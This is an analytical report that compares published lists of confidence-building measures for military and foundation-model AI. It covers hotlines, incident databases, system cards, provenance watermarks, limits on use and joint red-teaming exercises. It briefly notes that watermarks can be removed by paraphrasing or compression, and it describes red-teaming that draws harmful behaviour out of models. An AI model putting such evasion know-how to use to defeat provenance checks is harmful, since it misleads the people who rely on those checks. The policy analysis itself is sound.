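# Recurring and missing measures in proposed lists of AI confidence-building measures

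## What confidence-building measures are and how the lists are compared

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of a conflict starting from a misunderstanding. Examples include a direct line between two capitals and advance notice of a large military exercise. Diplomats developed most of the familiar measures during the Cold War for armies, navies and nuclear forces. Since 2020, researchers, companies, UN bodies and governments have published lists of comparable steps for artificial intelligence (AI). These lists address the worry that rival governments may misread each other's AI programs or end up in a crisis because an AI system failed.

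Some measures appear in many of the proposed lists, and others in almost none. A measure's absence is informative only if it could have counted as a confidence-building measure. If declarations of computing hardware, caps on the training of AI models, and inspections fall outside that category, their absence is not evidence of what the authors wanted. The history of the term mostly settles whether they do.

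### Confidence-building and arms control

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which keeps a public repository of military confidence-building measures (CBMs), defines them as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities", to keep a crisis from escalating, to ease military tension and to strengthen trust between countries. Each government chooses which measures to commit to, and can act alone, with one rival or with many. The parties don't need equal forces or a shared view of the threat.

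The best-known example is the original hotline, a direct link for emergencies between the governments of the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries set it up through the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which they signed in June, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships from harassing each other, for instance with simulated attacks. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to give 21 days' notice of maneuvers involving more than 25,000 troops.

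*East–West Confidence-Building* (Darilek 1998) contrasts the Helsinki measures with ordinary arms control, which limits or reduces states' weapons and forces. The measures were meant to make military activity more open and predictable, on the theory that secrecy breeds suspicion, suspicion leads to miscalculation, and miscalculation can lead to war. They did not limit anyone's forces and had no provisions for verification. Critics recognized early on that the measures could not stop an aggressor from announcing an exercise, and even inviting observers to it, as cover for a surprise attack, in which case the notice would have produced false confidence.

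Going by Helsinki alone, one would say that a CBM shares information, while arms control sets limits and checks that states keep to them. That description was out of date by 1986. In that year the same 35 states adopted a much tougher set of measures at Stockholm, after a period in which the Soviet Union had used large exercises near the Polish border to intimidate Poland. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) gives the main terms:

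- States had to give 42 days' notice of activities involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks.
- They had to invite observers from every participating state once an activity passed 17,000 troops.
- They could not hold an activity of more than 40,000 troops without announcing it a year ahead, or of more than 75,000 without announcing it two years ahead.
- They had to accept inspections from the air or on the ground, with no right of refusal.

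The third item is a constraint and the fourth is verification, and both were hard to agree on. NATO asked for on-site inspection in January 1984, a week after the conference opened, but the Soviet Union showed no willingness to accept it until the late summer of 1986. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, which Darilek thinks may have been too few. Still, inspection partly answered the old objection about false confidence, because a state planning an attack now had to either admit inspectors, who might discover the plan, or refuse them, which would itself have been a warning.

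Later agreements kept both elements. *Success or Failure* (Lachowski and Rotfeld, 2002) follows them through the Vienna Document, which succeeded the Stockholm Document. The 1992 version added more constraints on major exercises and strengthened verification. These commitments are politically but not legally binding. The Vienna Document still applies to all 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, though Russia permanently stopped implementing it in March 2022, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025).

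People have never agreed on where confidence-building stops and arms control begins. Kennedy (1963), announcing the hotline, called it a "practical step forward in arms control and disarmament", although it limited no weapons. Dewitt (1984), in *Confidence Building Measures in the Middle East*, quotes the strategist Jonathan Alford's view that CBMs can support arms-control agreements, and can also replace them where fast technological change makes such agreements impossible to negotiate or sustain. At the same Montreal conference, the Canadian analyst James Macintosh defined CBMs as a type of arms control. Macintosh suspected that writers who denied this meant only that CBMs should not deal with actual force reductions.

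The most defensible boundary is probably that CBMs change what rivals know about each other and how they behave, while arms control cuts or caps what they own. The difference is one of emphasis, and writers on AI have inherited this vague boundary. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) writes that CBMs cannot replace arms control treaties and "need not, as a rule," limit a country's development of AI. This wording allows for some CBMs that do, and Puscas suggests a constraint on AI in nuclear operations as one possible CBM.

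### Two ways of sorting the measures

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military confidence building measures* lists five categories in the UN repository. Communication and coordination includes hotlines between heads of state or military commanders. Observation and verification includes missions that check the information a state has given about its forces. Military constraints include limits on the number of weapons in use. Training and education includes the exchange of instructors between military academies, and cooperation and integration includes joint investigation of accidents with stored ammunition.

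The office's staff are not alone in counting constraints as CBMs. The UN Disarmament Commission, a body of member states, included military constraint measures in the recommendations on practical CBMs that it adopted by consensus in 2017.

A comparison of AI lists needs fewer than five categories, and the five overlap. *Confidence building in the arms control process* (Macintosh, 1996) uses three. Information measures share facts or open lines of communication, through published budgets, hotlines, notice of exercises, visits and seminars. Verification measures let one side check on the other directly, through observers, overflights, inspections or monitoring devices. Constraint measures restrict what a state may do, where it may place its forces, or which technologies it may develop and deploy. Macintosh's examples of technology constraints include agreements not to field-test new designs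 and not to produce specified new systems. These agreements are the closest parallel in the older literature to a limit on training AI models.

Macintosh had grouped measures differently in 1984, when sorting about a hundred proposals. Inspections were then classed as constraints, and declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, had a separate group. Macintosh thought declarations were a doubtful kind of CBM because nobody could confirm them. The grouping therefore depends partly on the classifier's judgment, but inspections and constraints counted as CBMs in both versions, as they did at Stockholm and do in the UN repository.

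There may have been good reasons to leave inspections or limits on training out of the AI lists, but the meaning of "confidence-building measure" did not require it. Declarations of computing hardware fit the term even more clearly, because they restrict nothing and, taken alone, check nothing. They belong with the information measures, the mildest group, and the repository has long included similar exchanges of information on national weapon holdings and the location of nuclear facilities.

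### Foundation models and compute

Many of the lists concern foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI adapted for ChatGPT, is a well-known example. Training consists of a very large number of small automatic corrections to the numbers inside the model. Most of it needs no human labelling, because the model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts (self-supervision).

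In AI, "compute" means the computing hardware and operations used to train and run models. It can refer to an amount of hardware, such as the number of specialised chips in a country's data centers, or an amount of work, such as the number of arithmetic operations in one training run. In principle, someone could count and report both, and proposals for declarations and training limits depend on this.

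Counting chips does not reveal what a model can do, however. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that a model's abilities are often unclear after training and emerge only under testing. Unlike an army, which knows roughly what a tank does before it announces an exercise, an AI developer may not know whether a new model can help someone build a weapon until people have tried to make it do so. AI lists therefore contain measures with no close military equivalent, such as the exchange of test results. Private companies build most of these models, so several measures depend on firms as much as on governments. The 2023 paper takes its headings from the UN repository but has none for constraints.

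### The ten measures and the scores

The comparison uses ten measures. The right-hand column places each in Macintosh's division.

| Measure | What counts | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | A standing direct channel between governments for crises or urgent notices | Information |
| Incident sharing | Telling other parties about AI failures, near misses or serious misuse | Information |
| Transparency documents | Published accounts of AI policy, or of a model's abilities, tests and risks | Information |
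| Evaluation sharing | Exchange of tests of AI models, test methods or test results | Information |
| Red-teaming or table-top exercises | Joint probing of models for dangerous abilities or weaknesses, or joint rehearsal of an invented crisis | Information |
| Provenance | Records or marks, including watermarks, that show where a piece of content came from | Information |
| Limits on use | A commitment to keep AI out of a particular role, such as the decision to launch nuclear weapons | Constraint |
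| Compute declarations | A statement to other parties of one's AI chips, data centers or large training runs | Information |
| Training limits | An agreed ceiling or ban on training runs above a stated size or kind | Constraint |
| Verification or inspection | Any means by which one party checks another's statements or conduct | Verification |

Some of these placements are debatable. Provenance marks, for example, also let a government check whether a video of a rival's leader is genuine. Limits on use and training limits have separate rows because a limit on use, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, still lets a state build any model it likes, whereas a training limit restricts what it can build. In 2013, a UN expert group on outer space made a similar distinction between CBMs that deal with behaviour and CBMs that deal with capabilities, which Puscas reproduces.

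Each list receives one of three scores for each measure. "Proposed" means that the list recommends the measure in its own right, whether governments or companies would carry it out. "Mentioned" means that the list discusses the measure without recommending it, perhaps as a historical example, a distant possibility or something too difficult for now. "Absent" means that the measure does not appear. For example, if a list recommends that states publish their military AI policies and remarks in passing that figures on data centers might one day be useful, it scores "proposed" for transparency documents and "mentioned" for compute declarations.

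This comparison uses its own ten headings and scoring rule, which none of the lists was written to fit. Another reader could reasonably score some borderline cases as "proposed" instead of "mentioned", or the reverse.

The main weakness of the comparison is the score "absent", because leaving a measure out does not necessarily mean rejecting it. The measure may lie outside the paper's subject, as watermarks do for a paper on autonomous weapons. Authors may also think it premature, expect another forum to deal with it, or not have thought of it. Shoker and colleagues state that their own list is not exhaustive. A reader who scored the Helsinki measures for inspection in 1975 would have written "absent", and might have concluded that inspection had no place in confidence-building. But the measures were modest in large part because of bargaining. The Soviet Union had the larger conventional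 forces in Europe and, as Lachowski and Rotfeld note, was not eager to accept constraints. Eleven years later, the agreed measures included inspection. Where authors explain an omission, their explanation is therefore better evidence than the score.

The scores also do not show how developed a proposal is, since a one-sentence recommendation counts the same as a detailed design. A list with more measures marked "proposed" is not necessarily better. Seven of the ten measures are information measures, so a list can score well without including anything that checks or restricts anyone. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs similarly says that the number of CBMs a country takes part in has no correlation with how secure or stable it is.

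## Lists for military AI, 2020 to early 2023

The early lists dealt with military AI, such as drones that steer themselves, software that warns of missile launches, and programs that advise commanders. The most detailed is *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It lists 13 measures and discusses the drawbacks of each.

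Horowitz and Scharre worry mainly about a war that nobody chose. A human officer ordered to defend a territorial claim without starting a war can work out what that means when something unexpected happens, but an autonomous vessel follows its programming, and nobody can call it back if it has lost its radio link. If it fires, the other side can't tell whether a government meant it to. They also worry that militaries afraid of falling behind will cut testing short and field unreliable AI.

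Horowitz and Scharre offer their measures as "preliminary concepts" and say they are not specifically advocating any of them. Read strictly, that would mean none of their measures could be scored as "proposed". This report therefore scores a measure as "proposed" if they put it forward as an option for states.

### Talking and testing

Four of the measures concern dialogue and general rules. States could promote norms, as the Pentagon did in 2020 when it adopted principles for its own use of AI. Academics from rival countries could meet in unofficial (Track II) talks, militaries could talk to each other directly, and governments could agree on a code of conduct. Horowitz and Scharre don't expect much from most of this. Track II talks commit no government to anything, which makes them safe but also limits their benefits. A code of conduct carries more risk, because a country that relied on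 it and held back its own programs would be exposed if a rival cheated. They think democracies are most likely to end up in that position, since democracies more often comply with what they sign.

Another four measures concern testing and safety. Leaders could publicly stress that military AI needs rigorous testing. States could publish how they test it without revealing what any particular system can do, much as the United States promotes legal reviews of new weapons but does not share its own. They could also agree on international testing standards, and let civilian scientists work together on AI safety, following the example of the joint American and Soviet Apollo-Soyuz space mission of 1975.

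The main objection to these measures is that they could help an adversary test its AI properly and so build more effective weapons. Horowitz and Scharre say that governments would have to weigh that danger against the danger of an adversary with unreliable AI, and they do not claim to know which is worse.

### The autonomous incidents agreement

The most developed of the 13 measures is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would set rules for how autonomous military vehicles behave when they meet another country's forces, especially in the air and at sea. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which dealt with harassment by warships. That agreement also gave the two navies ways to inform each other about ship and submarine movements, and set up regular consultations.

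Horowitz and Scharre also look further back, to maritime prize law, which European states developed mostly between the 15th and 19th centuries. Warships and privateers were out of contact with their governments for long stretches, so states needed rules that a captain could apply alone. The rules covered which ships a captain could attack, how ships had to identify themselves, and what happened to cargo and crew. A drone without a radio link is similarly out of contact, but it has nobody aboard to apply the rules.

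Under the agreement, a country might tell its neighbour before sending an autonomous patrol boat into waters they both claim. The boat would follow agreed rules, such as never firing unless fired on first. If it still did something alarming, officers on the two sides could use a channel, possibly a hotline, to ask at once whether anybody had ordered it.

Other countries can see whether a state is keeping rules about behaviour by watching its drones from nearby. The agreement would therefore allow some checking without inspectors, even though outsiders cannot read the drones' software. Horowitz and Scharre call that inability a major hurdle for verifying arms control.

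Ideally the rules would also enforce themselves, because breaking them would hurt a state's own interests. The shoot-second rule could work this way. If a government announces that its uncrewed ships will return fire, others have a reason not to shoot at them, and if every country adopts the rule, no machine fires first. A country could even declare such a rule without a treaty. But prize law shows how this can fail. Submarines in the First World War could not follow it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and their navies turned to unrestricted submarine warfare.

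The United States and China signed agreements on encounters between their forces in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. Horowitz and Scharre still find it encouraging that the agreements exist. They also cite Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, who in February 2020 called for CBMs between the two countries, including on military AI, and gave the 1972 agreement as an example.

A companion measure is to mark autonomous vehicles with paint, lights or a radio signal, so that an adversary knows how much the machine decides for itself. This is separate from watermarking AI-generated content and does not count as provenance here. A state can choose a false mark. Even an honest mark could be as dangerous as no mark if people trust it but misunderstand it, which may happen because "level of autonomy" is a vague idea and many systems have several modes.

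### Limits on use

The remaining three measures restrict what states may do with AI:

- States could declare some areas off-limits to autonomous systems, such as a demilitarized zone or the flight path of commercial airliners.
- Nuclear powers could agree that humans must control every decision to launch nuclear weapons.
- Nuclear powers could agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, fighters or bombers. Missiles would not fall under the ban, since they have always flown without a crew.

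Some lists published before 2024 included constraint measures, but these applied to military uses of AI, not to the training of models. Horowitz and Scharre compare AI to computers and electricity and think it unreasonable to expect militaries to do without it entirely, a view that leads naturally to limits on particular uses.

Each limit has difficulties. Off-limits areas would help most where countries dispute territory, but a government may fear that keeping its drones out will weaken its claim. The pledge on launch decisions would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated one, called Perimeter. A government that fears such an attack might feel safer with a dead hand and be less tempted to launch on an ambiguous warning, so banning the system could make a first strike more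 likely. The ban on uncrewed launch platforms looks easier because, as far as Horowitz and Scharre knew, no country had deployed one, although Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

They think cheating on the launch pledge would do other countries little harm, since most states would sign only if the pledge matched what they already did. For the same reason, the pledge would change few states' behaviour. It would be useful mainly for reassuring others and setting a norm.

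Horowitz and Scharre exclude arms control from the scope of their report, defining it as agreements to forgo actions such as fielding certain weapons or features of weapons. However, their list includes a ban on uncrewed nuclear bombers, which fits that definition. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) instead treats bans on particular military uses as arms control, and makes them depend on states being able to verify compliance.

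Verification came up two months after the CNAS report, at a panel discussion of a new study by the National Security Commission on AI, which the U.S. Congress had set up. Horowitz and Scharre had both advised the commission, and Horowitz was pleased that it had taken up some of their ideas. The commission recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the deployment of nuclear weapons, and then seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

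In CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), a listener asked how anyone could check such a promise. Horowitz thought verification would be "extremely tricky" but that the promise was worth having anyway. He pointed to the Biological Weapons Convention, which created a strong norm without a verification regime. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said there were no great verification methods yet, though she considered verification a promising technical problem. Kerstin Vignard, of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that states that insisted on verifiable agreements would be waiting for years. The three did not want the simpler measures to depend on verification, though none of them objected to it in principle.

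### What the neighbouring papers add

A few months before the CNAS report, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) made the historical case in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that states that have never fought with a new technology can't be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of war, and that dialogue can help them learn this sooner. They doubted that Cold War measures would succeed unless adapted to current conditions. They also discussed "stacking", in which states begin with modest measures and add others later. Puscas, who takes up the idea in UNIDIR's framing paper, notes that stacking works only if the first steps build trust.

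Puscas also draws on a 2021 article by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, *Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures*, to explain how a crisis might escalate. Clashes in disputed territory rarely grow into wars, because people expect human commanders to look for a way out. An AI system may respond in ways an experienced commander would not, even without a malfunction.

The framing paper is more a plan for finding measures than a list of them. Puscas wanted to map the technical risks of military AI before choosing measures, and to involve companies and academics in the choice. Unlike biological weapons and outer space, military AI has no treaty of its own, so states have fewer places to negotiate. UNIDIR's follow-up, *AI and International Security* (2023), lists verification and military constraints among the historical tools for building confidence.

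*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) was the paper that came closest to covering compute and inspection. It deals with AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues worked for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, with sponsorship from the State Department's arms control bureau. They drew their measures from a table-top exercise and discussions with scientists, engineers and officials. The measures fall into four groups: limits on AI in certain weapons and military systems, shared safety standards, better crisis communication, and education and collaboration.

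An appendix arranges the measures on scales by how much effort and cooperation they require. On the communication scale, the least demanding measure is a WhatsApp message from an American ambassador to a counterpart about an incident with an AI weapon. The most demanding is a discussion of the incident between the U.S. president and the Russian and Chinese leaders on a multilateral hotline. The safety standards scale runs from an official's statement about American testing of nuclear systems to a multilateral agreement on testing standards, "accompanied by verification inspections". A published list therefore included a verification measure by February 2023, but only as part of the most demanding version of a measure on safety standards.

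The same report covers compute, but outside the four groups. Its chapter on technical solutions records ideas from the discussions, including licences for using computing power, checks on where processors end up, and an agreement between global powers to track the development and purchase of compute. It also mentions "hardware-focused CBMs" without describing them. Wehsener and colleagues themselves wrote that compute was probably the most viable AI-related technology for verification. They had more doubts about the popular idea of an "IAEA for compute", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, because some states accept the agency's safeguards only through voluntary offers and others are outside the nonproliferation regime. They also left open whether governments should regulate the technology or its uses. At least one group of list-writers therefore took compute governance seriously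 before 2024 but did not include it among their proposed measures.

### Horowitz in 2026

Horowitz worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024 and has since returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), an article for the *Texas National Security Review*. The article still proposes the autonomous incidents agreement and human control of nuclear launch decisions. Horowitz now claims less for the naval precedent, writing that the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly" and that a version for autonomous systems would work best in peacetime. The article does not propose off-limits areas, marking, or the ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms. Horowitz now sets out both sides of the debate over that ban, including the argument that uncrewed submarines or bombers able to stay out for months could make a small nuclear force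 more secure.

The article's main argument is that a government has less reason to take risks with AI when it is more confident in its second-strike capability, its ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. Horowitz thinks North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation more tempting than the United States does. These governments may also be less willing to sign a pledge of human control, because they would gain more from an automatic trigger. If that is right, the countries that least need the pledge will be the easiest to persuade to sign it. The United States and China agreed on human control in November 2024, which Horowitz takes as evidence that even competitors share an interest in avoiding accidental war.

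Horowitz repeats the old objection to sharing test methods, warning that disclosure could reveal a country's capabilities or help an adversary make its AI more reliable, and expects the United States to be especially cautious while it fears that China will overtake it. The easiest measures may be those that improve safety without improving capability, like the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, but Horowitz admits that the AI equivalent is unclear.

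Horowitz does not mention compute declarations or training limits in the article. The article covers only algorithms for specific tasks and sets aside artificial general intelligence, so the omission is weak evidence of Horowitz's views on either measure.

### Scores for the 2021 report

| Measure | Score | Basis in Horowitz and Scharre |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Proposed | Direct military channel; possible hotline within the incidents agreement |
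| Incident sharing | Proposed | Consultation about incidents with autonomous systems |
| Transparency documents | Proposed | Published principles and accounts of testing processes |
| Evaluation sharing | Proposed | Common testing standards and openness about methods |
| Red-teaming or table-top exercises | Absent | None |
| Provenance | Absent | Marks apply to vehicles, not to content |
| Limits on use | Proposed | Human control of nuclear launch, no uncrewed nuclear platforms, off-limits areas |
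| Compute declarations | Absent | None |
| Training limits | Absent | None |
| Verification or inspection | Mentioned | Inspections as a traditional type of CBM; treaties with verification as one option for nuclear limits |

The scores for the hotline and incident sharing are somewhat generous. The hotline is an optional part of a larger agreement, and the consultations would cover encounters between military forces, not AI failures in general.

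The report's military subject explains why it omits watermarks and training limits, but less easily explains why it omits compute declarations. Horowitz and Scharre worry that as military power shifts into software, governments will find it harder to judge how strong their rivals are. Declarations of the computing hardware that each country's armed forces own would at least partly address this problem, but Horowitz and Scharre do not consider them.

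## The OpenAI and Berkeley workshop list of August 2023

The next list, published in August 2023, dealt with foundation models instead of purpose-built military AI. It came from a workshop that OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Shoker and colleagues wrote up the results.

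Ten of the 23 named authors worked for AI companies: five for OpenAI, two each for Anthropic and Hugging Face, and one for Microsoft. The rest came from Berkeley and from think tanks and research centres. Some participants chose to stay anonymous, and Shoker and colleagues state that their claims do not represent the views of any author's organization. Three of the authors, Andrew Reddie, Leah Walker and Alexa Wehsener, had also written the report on AI in nuclear command six months earlier, so they had already thought about monitoring compute.

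The participants wanted measures against human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons, and escalation caused by misperception. They left out cyber risks because other forums already deal with them. Human rights hardly come up again after the paper's introduction. Most of the measures address misperception, and a few address weapons, mainly the risk of a model helping someone make chemical or biological ones.

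There are two reasons to use voluntary measures instead of a treaty. UN talks on autonomous weapons cover recognizable weapons, and a language model usually isn't one. Foundation models also change quickly, and governments can revise or drop a voluntary measure more easily than a treaty.

Shoker and colleagues also argue that safety research is separate from performance research. For example, a model's ability to give information about nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to explain how to build a bomb is a safeguard. Rivals could therefore exchange safeguards without improving each other's models. This partly answers the objection that Horowitz and Scharre discussed in 2021, that sharing test methods could help an adversary build better weapons. The answer is convincing for refusals but less so for military systems, because making a drone fail less often also improves its performance.

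The paper's abstract lists six measures, and the introduction lists seven because it separates red-teaming from table-top exercises. An eighth, the publication of policies and procedures, has its own section but is in neither list. The paper has no plan for putting any of the eight into practice. In a summary the following month, Shoker and colleagues wrote that somebody still had to work out timelines, the roles of governments and companies, and who would be in charge.

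### Hotlines and incident reports

Governments would set up the hotlines, building on those their armed forces already have. An official could use one to ask who or what had caused an alarming event, which is harder to tell when software helps make decisions. Governments could also use the hotlines to tell each other in advance what they would not tolerate.

Shoker and colleagues illustrate the need for hotlines with the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had at first identified the plane as military. By their account, the commander of a second American ship correctly concluded that it was civilian, but trusted the Aegis more than human judgment and did not tell the Vincennes. The case is better evidence of the danger of trusting a machine too much than of the value of hotlines, because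 much of what went wrong was between American officers.

A hotline is also useless if the other side won't talk, as happened in February 2023. After an American warplane shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, according to a statement reported in *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (2023). China declined. Its defence ministry said the United States had used force against a civilian airship and so "did not create the due atmosphere" for a conversation, Mo (2023) reported in *China rejects US call for phone talks*.

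Both governments say China received a request and turned it down, so better equipment would not have helped. Shoker and colleagues describe this as a refusal to answer a hotline call, which makes it sound as if nobody picked up.

Their explanations of the refusal come from The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, said that China's military sees these channels as a disadvantage because they make it easier for the United States to continue activities such as patrols in the South China Sea. Victor Cha, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought that Chinese officers mainly want to avoid blame and don't want to take bad news to their superiors. The ministry's public reason fits Green's explanation somewhat better, since it implies that the United States had to earn a conversation.

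Attempts at direct contact between rival governments have both failed and succeeded. Green recalled that President Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang Zemin after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001, and never got through. But in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, the White House told the Kremlin about President Biden's secret trip to Kyiv hours before he left. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States and China agreed in November 2023 to reopen military talks.

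The workshop concluded that a hotline may work only if both governments have similar views of the dangers of foundation models and believe that CBMs make escalation less likely. Shoker and colleagues suggest that incident sharing and joint exercises could build that agreement. They may be right, though a government that distrusts hotlines may distrust the exercises too. They add that with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis communication between the other two.

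For incident sharing, the participants proposed a database of international security incidents caused by foundation models, perhaps concentrating on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Public databases of AI incidents already existed, but they consisted mostly of press reports, such as those about a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon. AI companies could start sharing incidents at an informal meeting. A more ambitious option was an international body that would collect reports, as computer emergency response teams do for cybersecurity. The body would need funding, enough staff to check the entries, and the trust of everyone reporting to it.

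The participants could not settle what counts as an incident. They distinguished the discovery of a dangerous new ability, such as designing a biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. They also did not know what would motivate anyone to take part, or how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. Other industries manage this with anonymized data, confidentiality agreements and security audits.

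Lawmakers have since supplied some definitions. California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident", and New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The main remaining disagreement is over whether to count near misses. The definitions used by the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) require actual harm, while broader ones include events that could have caused it.

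Even a legal definition can be hard to apply. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which counts a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident. A developer would first have to work out which laws those are and what a breach would look like in its own data.

Many governments have no rule on reporting serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records 27 provisions that require or recommend some reporting, and 78 confirmed gaps. Existing rules are also mostly domestic. When a company reports an incident to California's emergency services office, for example, rival governments do not learn of it.

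### System cards and published procedures

A system card is a developer's description of what a model is for, where it falls short, and what testers found when they tried to misuse it. Readers can learn this without access to the model, and the developer doesn't have to reveal how to build it. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023.

For models used in defence, Shoker and colleagues want the cards to cover the risk that operators will rely too much on the system. This would help outsiders make sense of an accident. They mention the controversy over a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which a 2021 UN report described as a lethal autonomous weapon used in combat. In their 2024 article, they add that a card could make a government more believable in a crisis. If the government had disclosed a weakness that later caused an incident, other governments would have more reason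 to accept that the machine had malfunctioned.

The main limit is that outsiders can't easily check a card. Cards often describe the base model, the version before the developer adapts it for the public and adds safeguards. Outside testers can usually use only the adapted version, if they get access at all, so they can't reproduce the results. Rival states also have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. Shoker and colleagues therefore want joint red-teaming to back up the cards. They also complain that many cards are on GitHub, a website for programmers that few policymakers visit, and that people outside machine learning can find them hard to follow.

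States that don't want to describe their models could still publish their policies and procedures. They could explain how they test AI systems, or what minimum standards a system has to meet before they buy it. If that reveals too much, they could name the people who must approve a worrying capability, or only say which capabilities need extra approval. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, partly does this, although Shoker and colleagues admit it does not satisfy all advocates.

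They don't mention another obvious limit, which is that a published policy may say very little. Shoker, who led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years and left the company in June 2025, later wrote about this problem in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. Shoker says the leading AI companies' policies on military use are vague and change often, which keeps the leadership's options open. OpenAI prohibited all military use when Shoker joined in 2021, then changed the rule in 2024 to one with few specifics. A foreign government reassured by the earlier policy would have been relying on something the company could change at will.

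### Watermarks and other marks of origin

In March 2022 a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Shoker and colleagues expected harder cases, including fakes that can hold a conversation and series of fakes released between real events to make a false history believable. They propose that AI developers mark what their models produce. Governments could also commit, even unilaterally, to using such marks in their diplomatic and security work.

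The two main techniques are cryptographic records and watermarks. A cryptographic record accompanies a file and can show which model made an image and how people edited it afterwards. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, writes standards for these records. A watermark is a signal inside the content. In text, it can be a sequence of words that would otherwise be improbable. C2PA calls watermarks a "soft" binding because they are easier to undermine than a cryptographic one.

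Watermarks are not tamper-proof, which Shoker and colleagues call a "severe restriction". People can remove some watermarks by paraphrasing a text or compressing an image. They can also add a watermark to authentic content, which might be worse in a crisis because a government could then dismiss a genuine video as a fake.

Watermarks can still be removed, and *Beyond Generation* (2026) treats relying on them alone as a vulnerability. But removal may leave evidence. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) tested six removal methods and found that detectors trained for each method recognized at least 99% of the altered images, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Such a detector could show that someone had tampered with an image, but not who had made the image.

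Other obstacles are commercial and political. Small developers may be unable to afford the technology, and larger ones may fear that marked images will put customers off. States often prefer tools that are hard to trace back to them, and may value AI-generated content for this reason. This is probably the most serious problem for a confidence-building measure, since marks can help a government show that its own messages are genuine but do little to stop a government that wants to deceive.

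### Joint tests and exercises

In a joint red-teaming exercise, people from several companies or countries would try to get harmful or unexpected behaviour out of a model. Red teams in cybersecurity look for technical vulnerabilities, but those testing foundation models often try to find out what the model can do, and they need little background in machine learning. Officials and diplomats could therefore take part and see the risks for themselves.

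The workshop's example was a public exercise at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention, for which companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied models. The annual Locked Shields exercise, run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, was an international precedent and drew more than two thousand experts from 32 countries in 2022.

Table-top exercises can be run without a model. Participants discuss what they would do in an invented crisis, which lets them learn each other's emergency procedures before they need them. Rivals could hold these exercises through unofficial talks. Shoker and colleagues suggest that the NATO centre could add foundation models to Locked Shields, and that UNIDIR could run a red-teaming exercise connected with the UN talks on autonomous weapons. UNIDIR is the more plausible host for rivals, because Russia and China are unlikely to send their experts to NATO.

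Shoker and colleagues concede that even simulations can be hard to organize where trust is low. In their 2024 article, they add that the largest models are so complex that people cannot question them long enough to discover everything they can do, so a test that finds no problems does not show that a model is harmless. They nevertheless consider red-teaming and evaluations probably the best tools available. They propose that countries exchange the results under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. The exchange would start with countries that had already endorsed an American initiative, while China had put forward its own proposal.

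The last of the shared-testing measures is dataset and evaluation sharing, which AI companies would mostly carry out. Shoker and colleagues mainly discuss datasets for refusals, in which a model declines a dangerous request. A company could share a collection of risky questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear science. Others could use it to train their models to refuse, and everyone could measure refusals against the same benchmark. This would especially help small companies that can't afford to hire many outside experts.

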